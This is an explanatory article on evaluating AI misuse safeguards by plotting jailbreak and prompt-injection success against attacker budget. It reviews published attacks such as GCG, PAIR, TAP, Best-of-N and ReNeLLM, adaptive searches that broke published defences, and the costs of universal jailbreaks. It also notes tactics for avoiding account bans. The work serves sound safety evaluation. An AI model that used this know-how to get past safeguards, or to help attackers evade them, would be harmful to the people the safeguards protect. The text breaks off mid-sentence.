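# Measuring AI safeguards by how attack success grows with queries and compute

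## What attempts, budgets and success rates are

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use safeguards to try to stop people from doing serious harm with the models. For example, safeguards should block someone who wants to make a nerve agent but still let a chemistry student get help with an essay. Testers usually measure how strong safeguards are by attacking them. They send the model a set of harmful requests, use whatever tricks they have to get it to comply, and report the share of requests it fulfilled.

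An attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attackers tried. Someone with a thousand tries will get more out of a model than someone with one, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries, or how much computing, money or time, the attackers used. Evaluators can address this by recording success at every level of effort and using the whole curve to measure the safeguard. Describing this method requires a few terms, mostly from computer security and statistics.

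### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the parties to a test

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Some safeguards act on people who already have access to the system, some prevent people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards of an imaginary developer. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate classifiers, which are models used only to sort text into harmful and harmless, screen each request and each answer. Users have to prove who they are, and the developer bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.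 Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on newly found attacks.

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of making inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work only once, on one request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable recipe. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of the five domains they test. Clymer and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires an automatic or trivially easy way to turn any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would.

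A test involves an attacker, a target model with any filters around it, and a judge that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as a loop. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge marks the response as a success or a failure. After a failure, the attacker proposes another prompt, and the run continues until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

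The judge may be a person, a text search or another AI model, and the choice can affect the measured success rate as much as the attack does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three small models. A judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the requests as successes, while one that looked for specific and convincing help counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

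A harmless example avoids this difficulty. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple", so a text search could judge every output without error. They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions meant to elicit the word and kept 285 of them for testing. Vicuna, one of their target models, avoided "purple" on only 10.9% of the test questions before it was trained not to use the word, and on all of them afterwards. Another model, trained the same way and asked what red and blue make, replied that the colour is "intermediate between the two". In this example, the training is the safeguard, and the attacker is anyone who tries to make the trained model write "purple".

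### From one attempt to a curve

An attempt is one response from the target. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds under stated conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate measures the share of the attacker's goals that were met, however many attacks each one took. If the attacker has several attempts at each request, the request usually counts as a success if any of them succeeds. ASR@N is the rate under that rule with N attempts per request.

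In this invented example, a tester makes up to 50 attempts at each of ten purple questions, stopping work on a question once the word "purple" appears. The word appears on the first attempt for two questions, and on attempts 2, 4, 4, 9, 20 and 45 for six others. It does not appear in any of the 50 attempts at each of the remaining two.

| Budget (attempts per question) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
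|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The table lists points on a success-budget curve. The budget here is the maximum number of attempts the attacker may make, but it could also be measured in tokens, computation, dollars or hours. The curve never falls, because once an attack on a question succeeds, that question counts as broken at every larger budget.

The success rate is very different when counted by response instead of by question. The tester in this example collected 186 responses, of which 8 contained the word, so the attack succeeded in about 4% of responses but on 80% of questions. The results for the two unbroken questions are censored, which means that breaking them would take more than 50 attempts, but the test doesn't show how many more, or whether any number would be enough.

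Most published figures are single points on a curve like this one. The International AI Safety Report (2025) gives a success rate of about 50% for sophisticated attackers with 10 attempts, which is ASR@10 in the notation above. That figure doesn't show the success rate after one attempt or after a hundred. Several groups have plotted the whole curve or recommended doing so, under various names. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting successful requests against the number of repeated attempts. Clymer and colleagues plot requests fulfilled against the time a human tester spends evading the safeguards, and Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against computation.

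The any-of-N rule suits an attacker who needs only one good answer and can recognize it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed. With ten independent attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to pass the first rule but has about a 35% chance of passing the second. The stricter rule may be more relevant for an attacker who cannot tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Success-budget curves use the any-of-N rule, so they measure whether an attacker succeeds at least once, but not how reliably.

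### Repeated attempts at a fixed probability

How fast should such a curve rise? Take a single request, and suppose that every attempt at it succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

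P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with p = 0.01, meaning that one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Against the same safeguard, the same attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400, if the provider does not ban the account first. A tester who allowed only one attempt would report that the safeguard holds 99% of the time, even though a patient attacker would almost certainly get past it.

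The formula also implies that, when p is small, the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success is roughly proportional to 1/p. If a safeguard lowers p from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance that at least one of 400 attempts succeeds falls from 98% to 33%, and the attacker needs about 4,000 attempts to bring it back to 98%. A tenfold reduction in p therefore means about ten times as much work for the attacker, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can make that many attempts.

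All this assumes that the N attempts differ from one another. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, every one of 400 attempts with that prompt will be refused if the first is. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies two possible sources of variation, randomness in how the attacker words the prompt and randomness in the target or its defences. It recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by N. A result near 1 means the attempts differed, though not necessarily that they were independent. A low result is a clear sign that there were far fewer than N different attempts.

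The formula also describes a single request, but a test set contains many, and some are much easier to break than others. Attacks succeed on the easy requests early and the hard ones remain, so the average success rate rises more slowly than the curve the formula gives for the average p.

### Work factor

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get round a protection its "work factor" and advise comparing it with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. If an attacker types guesses at a terminal and each takes, say, ten seconds, trying them all takes 53 days without a break. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Both can break the password, so whether it is good enough depends on the attacker's resources.

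Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate, even though the second took ten times as many attempts. They argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is unattainable. That seems right, but it makes the safeguard's adequacy depend on facts outside the model, such as what the harmful answer is worth to the attacker and how cheap computing has become. A safeguard can therefore become inadequate without changing, as the four-letter password did when the faster machine arrived.

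The purple experiments show the difference between the two questions. Kim and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model's weights and ran an automated search for a string of characters that would bring out the forbidden word when added to a question. Each step is one round of the search and uses far more computation than a single attempt. Against one model without special training, the search took 100 steps. It took more than 500 after the model was trained to avoid the word, and 2,300 after further training on examples of such strings. The attack still succeeded, and the most heavily trained version of that model avoided the word on only 8.7% of the test questions. A yes-or-no test would have recorded the model as broken all three times, without showing the 23-fold rise in the number of steps. These were small models, now several years old, so the size of the rise should not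 be assumed to hold for current systems. But Davies describes the same pattern in frontier models at the time of the talk, when testers broke every one of them even as the attacks became much harder to build.

Anyone can calculate the work factor of guessing a password by counting the possible passwords. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that many protections allow no such calculation, because an attacker can defeat them indirectly, such as by waiting for a hardware failure or searching for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Finding a jailbreak is much more like searching for a mistake than guessing a password, so testers have to estimate a model's work factor by attacking it. An attack they did not think of may take far less effort than any they tried.

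### Repeating, adapting and reusing

The simplest attacker sends the same request repeatedly, perhaps with random changes to the wording, and learns nothing from the refusals. The formula fits this attacker best. Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. None succeeded with one attempt each, but with 100 attempts each, half succeeded according to their stricter judge. A rough manual check put the share at about 42%.

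An adaptive attacker learns from refusals. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes one who revises the prompt after each failure, tries a new framing and gradually finds the defence's boundaries. Timm and colleagues call an attack dynamic if it keeps querying the target and adjusts to the responses. If an AI model rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's response, the attack is static, however elaborate the rewriting. In a dynamic attack, the attacker learns from failed attempts, so the success probability p changes from one attempt to the next and 1 − (1 − p)^N no longer describes how success grows with the number of attempts N.

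Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for prompt injection, a related attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack an AI agent that reads them. For each defence, the study compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the defences, the success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Adaptive attacks also tend to use more attempts, so unless both attackers had the same budget, part of such a difference comes from the extra attempts rather than from cleverer attacks.

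Someone who reuses a jailbreak found earlier doesn't need to search for one. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) treats this case separately. Its non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed page and knows nothing about the defence. Its adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds. Its transfer attacker uses pages optimised against a different agent, without querying the target or improving the pages further.

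If a reused jailbreak works, the success curve on the new target reaches most of its height at the first attempt. Counting attempts on that target leaves out the effort of the original search, which may have been done on another model or by another person. A universal jailbreak works for most requests in the domain, and anyone who obtains it can use it without repeating the search. Finding it can take weeks of work, after which another person may need only one attempt on the same model.

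## How a success rate without a budget misleads

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B-chat, a small open model. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. GCG searches automatically for a string of characters to add to the request.

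Chouldechova and colleagues used the description of the experiment to count each method's attempts. Generation Exploitation drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge marked only that one. GCG got a single response per request. Over 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt becomes a near-certainty, so the gap between 89% and 31% is very weak evidence about which method is better. The testers could have made the comparison fairer by trying 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search and counting any success.

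An attack counted as one attempt can also hide many queries. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG typically takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the target at each step, or 256,000 queries to build one string. Such an attack may therefore have run the model hundreds of times more often than a rival with 392 counted attempts, and neither success rate reflects the difference.

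To interpret a published success rate, a reader needs to know how many responses the attacker collected for each request, what rule turned them into one success or failure, and what work was done before the first counted attempt. Papers often leave these details vague. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means success on any of several tries in one well-known study, while in another it means the success rate of the single best prompt template, which the researchers picked after seeing how all of them did. The first figure tends to rise with the number of tries and the second with the number of templates, so the number of templates is also a budget.

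### What a single attempt leaves out

Some papers state the budget, but not next to the result. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives a formula for ASR that doesn't include the number of attempts. It states only in its description of the settings that each prompt ran once, with one randomly sampled response, so the rate is an ASR@1.

Models with the same ASR@1 can have very different curves. Suppose two models each have an ASR@1 of 20%. On the first, a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 20% however many times the attacker tries. On the second, every request has an independent 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so the rate reaches 89% after 10 attempts and is practically 100% after 50. The first model is far safer against an attacker who keeps trying, but a reader who sees only the ASR@1 can't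 tell the two apart.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. They gave 100 harmful requests to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 chat and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% in almost all the settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

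### When two rates can be compared

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a general argument on such cases. They argue that a measured ASR estimates an underlying probability. People compare two ASRs in order to compare the underlying probabilities, which makes sense only if those probabilities are of the same kind. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, which would be an invalid comparison however many patients took part.

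They call this first condition conceptual coherence. It requires testers to specify what counts as success, what population of requests the test set represents, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the resources available. The second condition, measurement validity, requires that the test measure the probability the testers specified. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another can violate it, and so can badly chosen requests. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

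Chouldechova and colleagues then used the same 160 requests to check whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than asking again. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each on Llama 2 7B chat. The best reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times, with very random sampling, and reached 83%. The 83% probably overstates how much harmful help repetition can extract, because some of the requests are mild, but the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests. The two studies also used different judges. At the least, anyone who reports a new jailbreak with N tries should show that it beats sending the plain request N times.

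Comparing two attacks on fully equal terms is hard, because attacks that make the same number of attempts may use different amounts of computation, and equalising the computation may make the number of attempts unequal. Plotting success against a stated budget doesn't remove this problem, but it lets readers pick the point on each curve that matches their question. To plot these curves, testers need a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from the old ones were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

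### The same budget for every attack

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when the budget changed. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, and an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack could collect only one. When both could collect up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

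He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They gave each of 11 published attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Every response counted as one call, including refusals, blocked answers and anything an attack generated to warm up, and each attack stopped working on a request after its first success. The main test set was the 200 standard text requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A second set, JailbreakBench, supplied another 100. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o, and the judge was Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier.

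Three of the attacks put the request into fixed, hand-written templates. Best-of-N randomly changes the wording and tries again. The other seven use a second language model, the attacker model, to write or improve the prompts. He et al. used the small Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model and repeated the tests with Mistral-7B. They counted calls to the attacker model separately.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the order of two attacks depended on the budget. TAP, whose attacker model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, broke 60.5% of the HarmBench requests within 5 calls, against 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls Best-of-N had broken 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The later gap is only nine requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at one budget. But the same crossing appears on JailbreakBench when they average over all five models:

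| ASR by target calls allowed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

PAIR, which revises its prompt after each response, ranked last of the eight attacks without fixed templates at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. It did better than Best-of-N at five calls but worse at 100, so accurate tests at those two budgets could lead to opposite recommendations.

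Simple methods did surprisingly well. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, has only eight templates but succeeded on an average of 90.7% of the HarmBench requests across the five models. Best-of-N averaged 81.3% with 100 calls. Of the seven attacks that use an attacker model, only ReNeLLM beat either of these methods.

ReNeLLM led at every budget, but counting only target calls leaves out some of its work. Before sending anything to the target, it rewrites the request, checks whether the new version still counts as harmful, and rewrites it again if not. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 60% on JailbreakBench with one target call per request, but also made an average of 17.46 calls to its attacker model. PAIR needed 13 target calls to reach 60% but averaged only 7.14 attacker calls. An attacker who fears losing an account would prefer ReNeLLM, while one with little computing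 power might prefer PAIR.

The size of this trade-off varies a good deal. In another configuration, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target, Mistral as the attacker model and HarmBench as the test set, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls, so ReNeLLM used barely more attacker calls than PAIR. Counting target calls also leaves out the labour of writing templates by hand, which makes CodeAttack look more efficient than it is.

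### Near-zero rates from weak attacks

A test that gives every attack the same budget still misleads if all the attacks are weak. He et al. also built their own attack, ReCode, from parts of the existing ones and tested it on newer models, with 20 target calls per request and GPT-4o as the judge. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, Best-of-N succeeded on 2% of requests, TAP on 12%, ReNeLLM on 54% and ReCode on 80%. A tester who used only Best-of-N would have reported that the safeguard was nearly perfect.

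Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions looked for this mistake in published research. They retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and for most of these the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences add protective instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, screen text with a separate detector, or run a check that is supposedly hidden from the attacker. The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search with little compute.

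Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their automated attacks propose a prompt, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2%, but the adaptive search reached 96%.

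Their tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, directly compare a fixed attack with a search of up to 800 queries. Among the defenses, PIGuard is a detector, MELON reruns the agent without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions, and Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust.

| Model and defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
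|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score. The last column can also mislead, because the median leaves out every scenario in which the search failed. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search failed in more than half of the scenarios, so the median over all scenarios would be above 800 queries instead of 73.5.

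Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day. This is a fair test of a claim to robustness, but it is less suited to judging whether a defence is worth having. The PIGuard detector more than tripled the median number of queries an attack took on Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped the attack entirely in 29% of scenarios, even though the attacker could see its confidence score, which many real attackers could not. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

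Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of systems for $20,000 in prizes. People succeeded in 100% of the 29 scenarios that they and the automated search both attempted, and the search succeeded in 69%. But as Nasr and colleagues point out, the 100% counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, while the search had one run at each. The comparison is therefore partly flawed in the same way as comparing 392 responses with one. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

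Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to find prompt injections. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, it found more working attacks than the human participants had, and it reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. In a separate experiment, an attacker model without this training queried a GPT-5-series model either in independent tries or in sequence, where it saw each result before the next try. Its success rate rose with the number of queries both ways, but it rose higher in sequence, and the gap widened as the budget grew. A success-budget curve therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as the safeguard's strength, and a stronger attacker can raise the whole curve without any change to the model.

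Other retests in 2026 mostly agree with Nasr and colleagues. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds to test nine defence set-ups meant to stop secrets leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That is much better evidence than zero successes from a short fixed list of attacks, though particular secrets are probably easier for a filter to detect than dangerous chemistry.

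A low success rate under an attack labelled "adaptive" can also be weak evidence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and a hand-written adaptive attack 2.6%. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so the lower adaptive rate mainly shows that this particular adaptation didn't help. Progent may well be strong, since it doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. The study calls the contrast with weaker defences suggestive rather than conclusive.

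### When one number is enough

Single success rates remain popular partly because they require few model responses. Sending 200 requests once takes 200 responses. In the *Fair ASR* tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Best-of-N used an average of 27.4 target calls per HarmBench request, or about 5,500 responses for one attack on one model. A developer who wants to test every new version of a model may not be able to generate that many responses each time.

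A single success rate can be enough for this purpose, which software engineers call regression testing. The developer keeps the requests, attack, budget, settings and judge the same and watches for changes in the rate. If it jumps from 5% to 15% between versions, something has probably gone wrong, even if a more determined attacker would succeed at a different rate. The developer first needs to repeat the test a few times to learn how much the rate varies by chance.

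One number is also enough when the rest of the curve would add nothing. If an attack has eight fixed templates and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the curve is flat after eight attempts. And if one attack beats another at every budget, as ReNeLLM beat the other attacks in the table, a test at any budget will show which is better. But testers usually have to plot the curves once to find this out. It might make sense to plot full curves for major releases and, between releases, check one point at a budget where the rate is well away from both 0% and 100%. ReNeLLM with 100 calls would be a poor choice for the five *Fair ASR* models, because it scored between 97% and 99.5% on all of them.

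A falling success rate deserves more suspicion than a rising one. Wallace and colleagues note that models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit to them and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. If the developer has trained on the attacks in the test, the rate can drop to zero while the success curve for a new attack barely changes. A fixed protocol is safer for comparing versions of one model than for ranking models from different companies, because the same judge may misclassify one company's refusals more often than another's.

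## Choosing what to count as the attacker's budget

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) tests an automated search for universal jailbreaks against two companies' safeguards for dangerous biology questions. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the models Anthropic uses to screen requests and answers, the search took about 660,000 queries and $330. Against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, it took about 800,000 queries and $210. OpenAI's safeguard therefore looks stronger than Anthropic's if the budget is counted in queries, but weaker if it is counted in dollars. These figures exclude the months the researchers spent developing the attack. The researchers' accounts were also exempt from bans. The search set off so many flags that the provider would probably have ended it early on ordinary accounts.

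Anyone who plots a success-budget curve has to choose one unit for the horizontal axis. These are the main candidates:

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | Who can observe it | Attacker it limits most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Exposure to the provider | Length of each call, private computation, manual work | Attacker, tester and provider | Someone who risks a ban |
| Tokens | Amount of text the models process | Size of the models | Whoever runs or pays for each model | Someone with a usage cap |
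| FLOPs | Computation by every model in the attack | Exposure, prices, labour | Only people who know the models' sizes | Someone running open models on limited hardware |
| Dollars | Everything the attacker pays for | Unpaid work, access that is not for sale | The attacker; others can estimate it from list prices | Someone with little money |
| Wall-clock time | Delay before the attack works | How many machines or people worked at once | Attacker and tester; the provider sees part of it | Someone with a deadline |
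| Expert hours | Skill and manual work | Computation, skills learned earlier | Whoever keeps the time records | Someone without skilled help |

### Calls and tokens

He and colleagues chose calls to the target model as their shared budget because every attack that works through a model's ordinary inputs and outputs has to make them, while only some attacks use a second model or a judge. Testers can count these calls even when the company keeps everything else about the model secret. Providers limit calls through quotas and rate limits, and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

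Papers differ in what they count, though. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) defines its query budget as calls to the target plus any calls to the attacker model, and leaves out calls to the judge. If an attack calls the target and the attacker model once each per attempt, ten attempts are 20 queries by that definition and 10 by the definition He and colleagues use. In the rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the target also rewrites the requests and checks the answers for refusals, so their limit of 25 responses leaves out some of the attacker's use of the target.

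A call that the provider flags also hurts the attacker more than one it ignores. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) made this point in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* about attacks on classifiers, which researchers had judged by total queries. Their attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some needed many more queries in total. Those attacks look worse on a curve of total calls, even though they may be the only ones an attacker could finish before losing the account.

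Calls also vary in length, which token counts capture. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports tokens per successful attack, and also calls, because some providers charge by the call. The paper's attack used fewer than 405 tokens per success on most targets, while PAIR and another iterative attack often used tens of thousands or even millions.

Attacks can rank differently depending on whether the budget is counted in calls or tokens. He and colleagues found that ReNeLLM made more calls to its attacker model than PAIR did, but *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that PAIR used far more tokens per query. The studies used different settings, so the choice of unit may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

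A token total is more useful when testers break it down. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) separates the tokens an attack uses from those a planning model uses to choose the next attack. It also reports how many of the planner's input tokens came from a cache, which matters because providers often charge less for them.

### Money, time and expert hours

Testers can measure the budget in dollars, as Timm and colleagues do by multiplying the tokens in an attempt by their price. Dollars can also cover rented computers and paid labour. But prices change, so testers should publish the quantities and the date along with the total. A low price can also be misleading if money isn't what stops the attacker. Davies and colleagues paid $330 for 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Almost any serious attacker could afford that,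 but few could make so many queries without losing their accounts.

Wall-clock time depends heavily on equipment. One published attack, BEAST, stops after one minute. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, dropped that limit because it made the attack impossible to compare with others, and let it use more computation. That makes sense for comparing attacks, but time is the right unit when the attacker has a deadline. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. At a made-up limit of 1,000 queries a minute, a search of 660,000 queries takes 11 hours and finishes before the next update, but at 10 queries a minute it takes 46 days.

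Expert hours are a suitable measure of the budget for attacks that people build by hand. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold rise. Davies reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. These figures depend on who the testers are. A novice might need far longer or never succeed, and the hours counted don't include the skills an expert gained by breaking similar systems earlier.

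Expert hours are also different from elapsed time. People spent about 3,700 hours over seven days attacking a version of Constitutional Classifiers, and they found one fully universal jailbreak. The total rightly includes the hours of everyone who failed, since nobody knew beforehand who would succeed. An automated attack may need no expert hours once someone has built it, so a safeguard that takes experts many hours to break may take the owner of a good attack program almost none.

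### Estimating computation

Processing a token takes more arithmetic in a large model than in a small one. Researchers estimate the computation for a forward pass, which means running the model on some text, as

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Attacks such as GCG also use backward passes, which calculate how changes to the input would affect the output. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

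Suppose a target model with 70 billion parameters processes 500 tokens. This takes an estimated 2 × 70 billion × 500 = 70 trillion FLOPs (70 TFLOPs). An attacker model with 7 billion parameters that processes 1,000 tokens uses 14 TFLOPs. An attempt that calls each model once therefore uses 84 TFLOPs, most of it in the target, even though the attacker model processes twice as many tokens. A backward pass through the target on the same 500 tokens would add 140 TFLOPs.

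Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this method to measure the compute used by three very different attacks. Their version of GCG tests 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient at every step. They count each step as 131 forward passes over the prompt, plus the compute for generating and judging a response. A template attack does no such search, so they count only the compute for the response and the judging.

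If the judge and the target both have 8 billion parameters, the judge accounts for around nine-tenths of the computation in a template attempt. This is because the judge read about 2,000 tokens per response on average in these experiments, while the target wrote 180 to 320. Many real attackers would read the answers themselves instead of using a judge. Boreiko and colleagues count a judge when it is part of the attack, for example because its verdicts guide the search. If a judge only scores the results for the researchers, its computation belongs to the test rather than the attacker's budget.

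Attacking a larger model takes more computation partly because each step takes more. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against a 7-billion-parameter model as against a 0.5-billion one from the same family. The larger model was harder to attack, with a success rate of 73% after ten steps compared with 99% for the smaller one. But it was also about 15 times the size, so much of the 20-fold rise comes from the extra computation in each step. Reporting the number of steps beside the FLOPs lets readers separate the model's resistance from the effect of its size on computation per step.

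### The dispute over a single compute axis

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs should be the common unit. The FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware or on how many prompts the attacker processes at once, although these can change the running time by orders of magnitude. Testers can also use FLOPs to add up gradient calculations, calls to an attacker model and calls to the target, which have no other natural common unit. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) used FLOPs to put four kinds of attack on one axis in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*.

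*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) compares its own attack, which manipulates the target's internal workings, with attacks that only send prompts. For each request, it measures the FLOPs its own attack used and gives the prompt attacks the same amount. If that is enough for nine ordinary responses, the prompt attacks get nine attempts. But an attacker without access to the model's internals couldn't use the paper's attack at any budget.

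He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can calculate the FLOPs for a closed model, because the company rarely publishes its size. A guess can change which attack looks cheaper. Suppose attack A makes ten calls to the target and ten to a private attacker model, and attack B makes one call to the target and 55 to the attacker model. With the call lengths and the attacker model from the example above, the totals depend on the target's size as follows:

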